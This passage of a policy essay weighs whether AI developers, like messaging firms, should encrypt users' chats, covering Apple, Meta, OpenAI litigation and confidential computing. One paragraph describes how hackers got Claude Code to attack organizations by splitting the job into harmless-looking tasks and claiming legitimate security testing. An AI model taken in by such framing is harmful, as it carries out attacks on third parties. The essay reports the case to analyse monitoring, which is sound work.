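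| Video calls | Wide but shallow | Adjusting video to slow connections, for now | Encrypted in the long run | Same as audio calls |
| Files and backups | A cautious minority | Recovery | Readable for most users | Apple can read them by default; encryption is optional outside the UK |

The forecast was mostly accurate. Its clearest mistake was about video, which firms had encrypted sooner than the researchers thought practical. Apple's FaceTime had encrypted video calls since 2010, and WhatsApp had since 2016. The researchers also thought that hardly anyone would want to keep the contents of a call, and saw no compelling feature that required the provider to listen. Companies now sell meeting software that produces transcripts and AI-written summaries, which Zoom turns off in its encrypted mode. A new feature can therefore require a provider to have access it didn't need before.

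Some of the needs are also less strict than they look. Apple's *Advanced Data Protection for iCloud*, a technical guide, explains that when several people edit an iWork document together, their devices upload the document's keys because Apple's servers must coordinate the changes. Proton, a Swiss company whose selling point is privacy, built an editor that lets several people work on a document at once without the company being able to read it. Apple could presumably have done this too, but its customers were not asking for it. Email is harder to encrypt this way. Apple says it leaves mail, contacts and calendars readable because they have to work with everyone else's systems, which no single firm can redesign.

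Apple, Zoom and Instagram all offered both an encrypted mode and a more convenient one that the firm could read, and WhatsApp has offered optional encryption of backups since 2021. The researchers had predicted that few firms would offer both, because building two versions is complicated. Optional encryption suits a firm that is unsure how many customers want it. It also leaves most data readable to the firm, since most people never change the setting.

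The rule's success does not by itself prove that firms were trying to win customers. A firm that wanted to escape warrants would also start with products that work without its access, because those are the easiest to encrypt. Evidence can distinguish the two motives only where a firm could have encrypted something and chose not to, or changed its mind.

### What Apple encrypts by default

iCloud is one such place. On an ordinary account, Apple encrypts 15 categories of data end to end, among them passwords, health records, payment information and browsing history. It holds the keys to another ten, including photos, notes, files and device backups, unless the user turns on Advanced Data Protection. It can read mail, contacts and calendars whatever the user does.

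Fear of liability explains part of this list, because stolen passwords and health records can do a lot of damage. But the list also includes Memoji, the cartoon faces people make of themselves, while Apple can still read family photos. Customers' need to recover their data explains that better. A customer who loses her encryption keys can make another Memoji or reset a password, but she cannot retake ten years of photographs, and she will probably blame Apple for losing them.

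Of the possible motives, the wish for fewer legal demands explains the list worst. Investigators want backups most because these hold much of a phone's contents and the police can get them without alerting the owner. Menn reported in *Apple dropped plan for encrypting backups after FBI complained* (Reuters, 2020) that American authorities obtained backups or other iCloud content in 1,568 cases in the first half of 2019, covering about 6,000 accounts. They also sought content from more than 18,000 accounts through secret intelligence orders in the same period. If Apple had encrypted mainly to avoid such work, it would probably have encrypted backups before cartoon faces.

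Apple encrypts the message history stored in iCloud end to end, but an ordinary iCloud backup contains a copy of the key, so Apple can read the messages of anyone who uses both. Turning off backups protects only one side of a conversation if the other person keeps them on. Tsai (2020), in *Apple Dropped Plans for End-to-End Encrypted iCloud Backups After FBI Objected*, a collection of commentary with the developer's own remarks, complained that most reporting ignored this loophole. The blogger John Gruber, quoted there, had heard from several technically skilled users who had assumed that Apple could not decrypt their backups. The arrangement suits Apple because it can advertise encrypted messaging and still help customers who forget their passwords, and those customers can't easily see where privacy gives way to convenience.

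Even with Advanced Data Protection on, Apple can see some information about a user's files, including when the user last changed a file and the file's checksum, a short number computed from its contents. Identical files have identical checksums, so Apple can store one copy instead of many. Someone with a copy of a particular file could also use the checksum to find out whether a user had it. Apple has promised to encrypt more of this information, but for now it has kept a little access to save storage, an ordinary business cost that belongs under A in the inequality.

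### The backup plan that Apple dropped

Apple once planned to give up the keys to iCloud backups. According to Menn, who spoke to six people from the FBI and Apple, the company told the FBI in about 2017 that it would offer users end-to-end encryption for phone data stored in iCloud, mainly to thwart hackers. FBI officials objected that they would lose their most effective source of evidence against suspects with iPhones. When the two sides spoke again the following year, Apple had dropped the plan and told the ten or so experts working on it to stop.

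Reuters could not establish why Apple dropped the plan. A former Apple employee had heard that the legal department stopped it because the company did not want public officials to accuse it of protecting criminals or use the plan as an excuse for a law against encryption. The same person said that after the fight over the San Bernardino phone, Apple had decided not to "poke the bear" again. Two former FBI officials thought the bureau had persuaded Apple, though neither had attended the talks. Another former employee suggested that Apple may have worried about customers locking themselves out.

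Tim Cook gave the last of these reasons publicly in a 2018 interview with a German publication, which Tsai quotes in translation. He said that Apple kept a key because "some users lose or forget their key" and then expect help, and that he expected Apple to stop keeping one eventually. According to Menn's chronology, Apple had already abandoned its plan some months before, so either Cook was not being fully frank or Apple had only postponed the plan.

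Fear of locking customers out is a good reason not to encrypt everybody's backups by default, but a weaker reason not to offer encryption as an option, and the plan Menn describes covered only users who opted in. Fear of government retaliation, R in the inequality, better explains why the firm offered no option. On this evidence, expected retaliation can outweigh a firm's gains from sales, saved work and reduced liability. But the evidence is second-hand, and nobody who made the decision has explained it publicly.

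Google's behaviour makes both excuses look weaker. In October 2018 it announced backups for Android phones that it could not read. The phone creates a random key and locks it with the owner's passcode, which the owner types every day and so is unlikely to forget. A security chip in Google's data centre protects the locked key and permanently blocks access after too many wrong guesses. Google cannot change the software that enforces this limit without erasing the chip, which removes one of the usual ways to undo such a design. Two people familiar with the project told Menn that Google gave governments no warning and chose a time when encryption was not in the news. No comparable public dispute followed. Google may have had less to fear because its backups were smaller, limited to 25 megabytes of data per app, and because it had not just fought the FBI in court.

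In December 2022 Apple offered the encryption it had shelved, as an option called Advanced Data Protection. Customers who turn it on must first set up another way to recover their data, either a trusted friend or relative who can help or a long recovery key. Their phone then has Apple's servers delete their copies of the encryption keys and creates new keys that Apple never receives. This closely matches the customer explanation, because Apple gives the protection to people who want it enough to risk losing their data and spares everyone else that risk. The option can only modestly reduce the burden of legal demands as long as most customers keep the default.

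### The withdrawal in Britain

In January 2025 the British government secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to keep the ability to help investigators. The Washington Post reported the next month that the government had demanded access to the encrypted data of Apple users everywhere. On 21 February 2025 Apple stopped letting new users in the UK turn on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to ten more categories of iCloud data. Apple said it was "deeply disappointed" and that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. iMessage, FaceTime and the 15 iCloud categories that are end-to-end encrypted by default remain so in Britain.

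Apple then challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases. *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a timeline by the campaign group Privacy International, which brought its own case, cites press reports from October 2025 that the government had replaced its first notice with one aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a new one in the summer of 2026.

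On 19 November 2026 the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice, after the government had refused for almost two years to admit it. Crane (2026) reports in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* that the judges inferred the government had itself authorized briefings to the press, and held that anyone with a passing interest already knew about the notice. They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson, quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

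The feature remains available elsewhere, and Britons who turned it on before the withdrawal still have it. Apple cannot switch it off for them, because their own devices hold the keys and would have to upload them. Apple has said that these users must eventually turn it off themselves to keep using iCloud, but it had set no deadline by late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Tsai (2026), in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*, wonders whether Apple will really lock them out. Apple could easily withdraw the design from future customers, but reversing it for existing ones is proving quite hard.

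The Carnegie paper's forecast assumed no new mandates, so it does not cover the UK case. Government pressure explains why Apple withdrew the feature there. None of the three motives does, since Apple lost something that attracted customers, had to answer warrants again and went back to holding data that thieves could steal. The customer motive does explain why Apple withdrew the feature openly. Secret access to encrypted accounts would have damaged its credibility with buyers worldwide, while an open withdrawal limited the loss to UK users who would have turned the feature on. Apple has since gone to court twice over a setting that most customers leave off, which may reflect principle or a fear that other governments would make the same demand.

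### Messenger and Instagram

Meta owns Messenger and Instagram and earns its money from advertising on both, but it treats their encryption differently. Under the Carnegie rule, both should encrypt personal messages, because the provider doesn't need continuing access to them. Messenger still encrypted personal chats by default in 2026, but in March of that year Meta announced it would remove Instagram's optional encryption.

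Instagram removed encrypted messaging on 8 May and can now read the content of direct messages, including images, videos and voice notes, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*. Meta said it removed the feature because few people used it, and advised anyone who wanted encrypted chats to use WhatsApp, as Digital Watch's *Meta removes encrypted messaging from Instagram DMs* also reported.

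In *Built to fail*, Sifaoui (2026) rejects this explanation. Instagram's encryption was off by default and available only in some regions, so few people would have used it however much they valued privacy. The objection is sound, though limited, and the gift-card experiment by Acquisti and colleagues supports it. Low use does not prove that Instagram's users would have minded encryption or ignored its loss. But low use does explain why Meta saw little point in maintaining a second version of its messaging system for so few people, and expected few to leave when it stopped doing so.

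Meta gave up encryption on Instagram, so it can now see messages there and must report any abuse material it finds. This undercuts an argument its critics could make, that it encrypted Messenger to avoid knowing about crimes in private chats. That motive would have given Meta more reason to keep encryption on Instagram, where strangers can find children easily and Meta has more to be blamed for. A wish for fewer legal demands doesn't explain the decision either, because the police can now ask for Instagram messages that Meta could not previously have supplied.

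Competition could explain both decisions. People use Messenger to talk to friends and relatives, and its rivals iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal all encrypt by default. People use Instagram mainly to look at pictures and videos, and its closest rival, TikTok, had not encrypted its messages end to end either. On this view, Meta encrypts messages where it might otherwise lose users to an app that does.

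Pressure over child safety may also have played a part. Meta was on trial in New Mexico when it announced the change, though the jury's verdict came later and so cannot have caused it. *Meta Removes End-to-End Encryption from Instagram Messages, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, links the removal to automated scanning for harmful content, but Meta did not give that as its reason. If child safety had been the main concern, Meta would more naturally have started with Messenger, which its own staff had warned about so strongly.

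### The pull of training data

The Carnegie paper also forecast that some providers would have a new reason to keep access, which was to collect data for machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. Since nobody could predict which data would prove useful, and storage was cheap, firms would stockpile it. A provider might even keep emails that users had deleted unless it had promised not to. This was a good guess, made more than three years before ChatGPT.

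Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) observe in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that encryption made business sense for about a decade, because companies that protected users from surveillance won praise and lost little by it. AI has changed these incentives. Developers have used up much of the good text on the public internet, which makes private text more valuable, and firms now want AI features throughout their products, sometimes at the expense of existing features and profits. Knodel and colleagues warn that companies may therefore reconsider leaving encrypted messages alone.

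This corresponds to a rise in A in the inequality. The imaginary firm gained only $1 million a year by binding itself, so it would keep its access if training data raised the value of that access by more than $1 million a year, even if its customers cared about privacy as much as before.

Knodel and colleagues point out that training a shared model on encrypted messages breaks the promise of encryption even if no employee reads them, because the model's answers to one user would then depend on other users' private messages. An attacker might be able to extract some of those messages. AI features that run on the user's own phone avoid the problem, and firms are also trying to run such features privately on servers.

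Consumers and regulators can push the other way. Knodel and colleagues cite research suggesting that consumers are more sceptical of AI products than companies are, and they expect regulators to be stricter about private messages than about public posts. Brazil's data protection authority has already intervened over the use of posts, suspending a change to Meta's privacy policy that allowed AI training on Brazilians' data. It lifted the suspension only after Meta made a series of corrections.

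In March 2025, when the paper appeared, encrypted messages on the major platforms were still off limits for training. No large messaging company has since announced that it trains shared models on them. WhatsApp and Messenger have kept their encryption, and Apple has been working to extend it to texts between iPhones and Android phones. Instagram's removal of encryption is the one major retreat that fits the warning, but low use and weak competition explain it without assuming that Meta wanted the data. Meta said in 2025 that it did not train its AI on private messages between friends and family unless somebody in the chat shared them with its assistant. Encryption used to enforce that for Instagram users who had turned it on, but they now rely on a promise that Meta can revoke.

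The incentive has had more effect on new kinds of conversation. Meta has put its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp, where people can question it in what looks like an ordinary chat. In November 2024 the first screen told users that their personal messages stayed private but that Meta might use their messages to the AI to improve it. Knodel and colleagues found this ambiguous, since many people would take "personal messages" to include what they type to the assistant. In December 2025 Meta also began, in most countries, using conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Meta could do this without decrypting private chats because it could already read the messages users sent to the assistant.

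## The case that AI developers have the same reasons to bind themselves

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the companies that run the chatbots can usually read all of it. An AI developer that gave up this access might hope for the same three benefits as a messaging firm. Customers might trust it more, courts and police would have less to ask for, and a theft of its data would do less harm. Each of these reasons is in some way stronger for an AI developer than it was for WhatsApp or Apple.

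### Trust

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that people "pour their heart out about their most sensitive medical issues" to ChatGPT (*Encryption Could Be Coming to ChatGPT, Says Sam Altman*). Moxie Marlinspike, who built Signal, argues that users misjudge who is listening. A chat with an AI feels like a talk with a friend, but he calls it "a huge group chat with many, many more people" (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*). Some of those people are paid to read the conversations, as Tom's Guide reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*.

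A chatbot depends on candour more than a messaging app does, because its answers improve as the user tells it more. Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane's model gives a rough idea of how much distrust could reduce the value of a service. A customer who expects no exploitation discloses *y* = 1/2, and the service is worth *v*/4 to her before subtracting the price. If she expects exploitation at a level of one third, she discloses only 1/3 and the service is worth *v*/9, less than half as much.

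Business customers have already acted on such concerns. From June 2026, Anthropic required businesses using its Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, for security reasons. The rule overrode contracts for "zero data retention", under which a developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. Many businesses declined to use the model, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, also refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

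Anthropic admitted in August that its data-retention rule could "pose real risks to our business success", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Soon afterwards it softened the rule, letting eligible companies use the model temporarily without retention, after which they would store the data on servers they chose.

These refusals are better evidence of demand than the surveys about messaging apps, because the customers went without a product they could have used. But most of these customers had been satisfied with a contract, which is a promise that can be revoked. There is less evidence that consumers would leave. In June 2025 a complaint that OpenAI was keeping deleted chats drew more than a million views on X, yet OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that November.

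### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

That complaint arose from a lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their models. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased. The newspaper's lawyers argued that those chats might contain copies of its articles. OpenAI obeyed at once but did not tell users until 5 June, according to VentureBeat (2025).

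The order covered free accounts, the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models without a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI said that customers with such agreements were unaffected because it never had their data. The order also excluded large companies and universities on the Enterprise and Edu plans. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

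By then the two sides were fighting over how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) states that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) starts its account with a request for 120 million, to which OpenAI responded by offering 20 million, "surely more than enough". The newspapers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the 20 million and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this in November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with names and other identifying details removed.

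OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, and told users that the Times wanted to invade their privacy. In a letter to the court, it argued that no judge would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, called OpenAI's stance reasonable as public relations but not as a legal response (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025)). Only the newspapers' lawyers and hired experts would see the chats, and the newspapers had not asked to publish them.

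On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order. He agreed that even chats without copied articles were relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers for readers. He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of names and the court's confidentiality order protected those interests well enough. According to National Law Review, he also distinguished ChatGPT's users from people whose phones the police had tapped, because the users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily.

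In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe as recently discovered. They dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order brought the total to 108 million conversations, after OpenAI had resisted producing the first 20 million. In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence", in the words of a lawyer quoted by ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Among other things, they accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

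If users alone had held the keys to their saved chats, OpenAI could have produced only scrambled text. It could also have kept less data. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Law that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much. Deleting old chats sooner would be much cheaper than redesigning the service, though many users want a chatbot that remembers them.

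### Liability for what the model wrote

The dispute shows a motive for self-binding that messaging firms hardly had. Saved chats can become evidence against OpenAI because ChatGPT writes one side of every conversation, whereas WhatsApp's messages come from its users. By November 2025 OpenAI also faced at least half a dozen lawsuits alleging that its models were psychologically manipulative and harmful. Sag said he "absolutely" expected the plaintiffs in such cases to ask for chats too.

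A developer that could not read its users' chats would have less to hand over in these cases. But a user who sues can produce her own copy of the conversation, and the developer would lose any evidence that might have cleared it. If it starts encrypting while a lawsuit is under way, its opponents will probably accuse it of destroying evidence, as the newspapers have already accused OpenAI of doing.

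AI developers also face the more familiar risk of theft. OpenAI calls itself one of the most targeted organizations in the world, and says that people entrust it with files, passwords and payment details as well as confidences. A thief who copied its chats could blackmail people, impersonate them or steal from their accounts. As with messages, ordinary encryption would remove much of this risk, and encryption whose keys the company doesn't hold would remove more.

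### Government requests and "AI privilege"

Governments still request very little user data from OpenAI. The table combines OpenAI's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 with the latest count in its *Trust & transparency*. "Content" means what users and the model wrote, and "non-content" means account details and similar records.

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
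| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

Meta receives hundreds of times as many requests. At the $245 that Google charges for a search warrant, OpenAI's 794 requests would have cost it about $195,000 to answer. Most of them did not seek content, so encryption would not have spared OpenAI the work. The growth in requests could worry OpenAI, since the total rose elevenfold in a year and a half. When governments ask for content, they usually get some, as they did in 62 of 75 cases in late 2025. OpenAI (2026) has also published a procedure for lawyers who want user data in civil cases, which suggests that such requests have become routine.

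In June 2025, after the preservation order, Altman proposed a different remedy. He wrote that society might need "AI privilege", and that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". Privilege is a legal rule that stops courts from forcing people to reveal certain confidential conversations. Altman later predicted that "one really big case" would convince people that a different approach was needed.

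Privilege would bind the courts but leave OpenAI free to read the chats. The company would get much of S (the saving on legal demands) and keep A (the value of access, including the use of chats as training data). A developer that wants to keep its data should therefore prefer privilege to encryption. But encryption is the only one of the two that it can adopt without anyone's permission.

### OpenAI's encryption plan

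While the preservation order was in force, Altman said that OpenAI was "very serious" about encrypting ChatGPT, probably starting with temporary chats, which do not appear in a user's history. On 12 November 2025, five days after Wang ordered it to produce the 20 million conversations, OpenAI announced that its long-term plans for ChatGPT included client-side encryption, in which the user's device scrambles messages before uploading them. OpenAI wrote that such features would keep private conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". It said they were in active development and promised more details "in the very near future".

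OpenAI had apparently not launched the encryption by early December 2026. In October it introduced Locked Chats, which hides chosen conversations from a user's history and search results behind a PIN. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, reports that the feature does not change how OpenAI stores the conversations or whether it trains models on them. Users who forget the PIN may lose their locked conversations permanently, so they take on the main risk of encryption without its main benefit, which is that the company cannot read what they write.

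The plan also left room for more access than "even OpenAI" suggests. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that automated systems would look for safety problems and that a small team of people might review the most serious cases. OpenAI did not explain how the team would read chats that nobody at the company can open. Client-side encryption can hide saved conversations, but OpenAI would also need confidential computing to hide a question while the model answers it.

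The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced the announcement. OpenAI was telling users that it was on their side against the Times, and promising encryption supported that message even if the company never delivered it.

### How private AI processing works

Suppose Alice wants an AI summary of a long group chat, but her phone is too weak to run the model. Private AI processing lets a company's server write the summary without revealing her messages to the company.

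The company first publishes a fingerprint of its server software (a short number computed from the code) in a public record. When a server starts, its processor computes the fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip. Engineers call this signed fingerprint an attestation.

Alice's phone requests the attestation and checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the public record. The phone sends her messages only if both checks pass, and it encrypts them so that only a key inside a sealed part of that server's memory can decrypt them. The model writes the summary there, and the server encrypts it for Alice's phone and erases the messages. The server's operating system and the company's administrators should see only encrypted data throughout.

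WhatsApp's version uses sealed hardware from AMD and Nvidia, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). It must also prevent an attacker from routing a particular person's requests to a particular machine, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Meta — Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). Otherwise, the attacker could tamper with one server and send that person's requests to it.

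Another method, fully homomorphic encryption, doesn't require trusting the hardware. It lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, which gives the same confidentiality as end-to-end encryption. But NYU DeTaIL Lab's *AI Assistants* explains that it needs far too much computing power to be practical for AI models.

### Five products

In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips, and Apple publishes the server software so that researchers can inspect it. Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Google's Gemini models and first supported Pixel phone features such as summaries of voice recordings.

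Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced Private Processing, a WhatsApp system that can summarize messages and suggest replies. Using it is optional, and people can prevent others from using AI features on their most sensitive chats. By May 2026 Meta had extended the system to private text conversations with its assistant, Meta AI.

The other two come from privacy specialists. Marlinspike runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations he says he cannot read. Proton, the Swiss firm with the encrypted document editor, offers one called Lumo. Proton promises on its *Lumo* page that it keeps no logs and that only the user's device can decrypt her saved chats. Unlike users of the other systems, Lumo's users must take Proton's word for what its servers do while they answer a question. Proton publishes Lumo's code, but this does not prove that its servers are running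 that code, as attestation would.

| Product | What the firm cannot do, if the design works | What the firm can still do | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Read or keep the requests a device sends | Change the software on phones and servers; it also designs the chips | Devices |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Read what certain phone features send | Change the software; read ordinary Gemini chats | Advertising |
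| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Read the messages it summarizes, or private chats with Meta AI | Change the software; read ordinary chats with Meta AI | Advertising |
| Confer | Read users' chats | Change the software; see who has an account | Subscriptions |
| Proton's Lumo | Read saved chats | Change its servers to record new questions | Subscriptions |

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and each has given up access to one part of its AI service while keeping access to a larger part, much as Google did with location records. Apple, Confer and Proton lose less by being unable to read conversations, because their customers pay them directly.

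### Whether sealed hardware is as good as end-to-end encryption

The Electronic Frontier Foundation doubts that sealed hardware, or "trusted execution environments" (TEEs), can match the mathematical guarantees of end-to-end encryption (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*). WhatsApp can deliver Alice's message without its servers ever holding a readable copy, but summarizing the message creates a readable copy for a moment inside a machine in a data centre, where only the hardware keeps others from reading it. The Foundation is less worried about AI that runs entirely on the user's device.

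The company that promises not to look may also physically control that machine. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, points out that researchers have extracted secret keys from some chips meant to protect them. If a government forced Meta to extract the key from one of its own servers, whoever held the key could make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one, and Alice's phone would trust it. The ACLU article *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, by the technologist dkg, calls the foundations of such systems "shaky", especially against a firm as powerful as Meta.

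Software mistakes can also expose the data that sealed hardware is meant to protect. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that the security firm found before launch. These flaws compromised the system's privacy, and Meta fixed all of them. The report concludes that sealed hardware is no "silver bullet", because attackers may be able to exploit any input that the chip does not measure.

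Defenders can reply that end-to-end encryption doesn't rest on mathematics alone either, since the provider writes the app and can change it with an update. Attestation makes changes to server software harder to hide. If Meta installed altered software on its servers, users' phones should refuse to connect unless Meta published the new software's fingerprint, where outside experts could notice it. And if the server really erases each conversation, someone who breaks into it today cannot read what Alice asked last month.

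Knodel and colleagues take a middle position. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, a summary of their analysis in Tech Policy Press, finds that sealed hardware does not provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption. In their full paper, they say that processing on a server may be compatible with such encryption if no third party can see or use the messages without breaking encryption and the system uses them only to answer the user's requests. They want AI to run on the user's device where possible, and AI features in encrypted apps to stay off until the user turns them on.

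Who is right depends on what the sealed hardware replaces. In WhatsApp, it adds a risk to messages that only the sender and recipient could read before, so the EFF's objection is strong. For a chatbot such as ChatGPT, it would replace a system in which the company can read and store everything, and it would be an improvement even if a determined government could defeat it. It would also have changed the dispute with the Times, because lawyers were asking for stored conversations and a system that erases each conversation would have had none to hand over.

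### Who has adopted such designs

Most adopters had already built a business on privacy or promised it to their users. Apple had advertised the privacy of its phones for years. WhatsApp could not easily add AI features that sent its users' messages to Meta in readable form. Privacy is the main selling point of Confer and Proton. Google is the important exception because it develops some of the world's leading models, but it started with phone features rather than its chatbot. Meta also develops models, but it adopted the design for WhatsApp.

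OpenAI and Anthropic have done less. Both offer zero data retention to some businesses, and both have promised ways to check for misuse while the data stays on the customer's servers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes an option, still in development that August, to store content on its own servers under keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI's software would still scan the content for misuse and report the type of activity it found. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that a company's systems may be able to see data that its employees cannot, and that neither developer has explained how its software would read data the company says it cannot see.

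The obstacle is not mainly technical. Marlinspike, who also criticizes how AI companies monitor users for misuse, said in October 2026 that the big laboratories could build a private service like his. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their largest concessions to businesses, which negotiate contracts and can switch providers. Axios reported that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

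## The case that AI developers have stronger reasons to keep control

WhatsApp can deliver messages just as well without reading them. An AI developer, by contrast, has to run its model, sell access to it, fix it when it goes wrong and take responsibility for what the model writes. These tasks are all harder if the developer cannot see how people use the model or cannot change it.

Access to users' conversations and control over a model are separate powers, and developers have different reasons to keep each. Access helps them train models and catch misuse. Control lets them repair or withdraw the model and keep rivals from copying it. Courts and regulators may expect developers to have both.

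### Conversations as training data

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. All six appear to train their models on users' chats by default. Some keep the chats indefinitely, and four appear to include children's chats in their training data. King and colleagues argue that the shortage of new text on the web gives developers an incentive to collect as much as they can from their own customers.

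Anthropic once trained on consumers' chats only if they turned the setting on. It reversed that default in August 2025, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users to accept or refuse sharing their chats by 8 October if they wanted to keep using Claude. If they accepted, Anthropic would keep new chats for five years instead of 30 days. The terms for businesses, governments and schools did not change. Anthropic made the change with new terms and a pop-up window, which shows how easily a firm can drop a revocable promise once data becomes more valuable.

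Developers also learn from conversations where their models go wrong, whereas WhatsApp does not need to review messages to deliver them well. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and criticize the replies. Internal documents show them training ChatGPT to be less inclined to flatter and agree with people, and to stop presenting itself as human. The reviewers do not see usernames, but according to The Next Web's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026), they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live.

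Developers can evidently manage without some of the data, since Anthropic sells the same models to businesses whose chats its consumer terms don't cover. A developer could encrypt every conversation by default and ask for volunteers to share theirs. But the gift-card experiment by Acquisti and colleagues suggests that few people change a default. Volunteers would also tend to withhold their most sensitive conversations, where a bad answer can do the most harm. The need for training data is therefore a good reason to leave the default as it is, but a weaker reason to refuse privacy to customers who ask for it.

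Training on people's conversations has legal risks too. King and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete both personal information and the algorithms they had trained on it. At the time of the study, the commission had not acted against any large chatbot developer over privacy. The European Union's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify them. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats, OpenAI did not answer until after the story appeared, when it pointed to a help page.

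### Watching for misuse

Developers also read conversations to catch people who use their models for fraud, hacking or violence. Automated systems scan what users write and flag what looks dangerous. Staff review the worst cases and can ban the account or call the police. According to Wheeler, Anthropic may process flagged chats even if the user has opted out of training.

Anthropic described one such case in November 2025. Hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations. They split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, and told the model it was helping a security firm with legitimate tests. A model that considers each request separately can miss a plan like this, while a developer that sees the whole series is more likely to notice it. Claude Code also did hacking for the attackers, whereas criminals who plan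 crimes on WhatsApp use it only to communicate.

Anthropic's retention rule for Fable 5 is the clearest sign of how much the company values this monitoring. The rule applied even to businesses whose contracts prohibited retention, so a desire for training data does not easily explain it.

Monitoring also detected Jesse Van Rootselaar before she committed one of Canada's worst mass shootings. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that systems that scan for misuse had detected her ChatGPT account the previous June. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, though it says it considered doing so (Associated Press, 2026). Its stated policy is to notify them when conversations "indicate an imminent and credible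 risk of harm to others", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Sam Altman has apologized to the town.

A developer with no access to its users' chats could not have had this warning. But a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, which is hard when there are so many users. Suppose, with invented figures, that a billion people use a chatbot in a given week and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones. Reviewers would have to look at the chats of more than 1,100 harmless people for each dangerous one.

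### Marlinspike's objection

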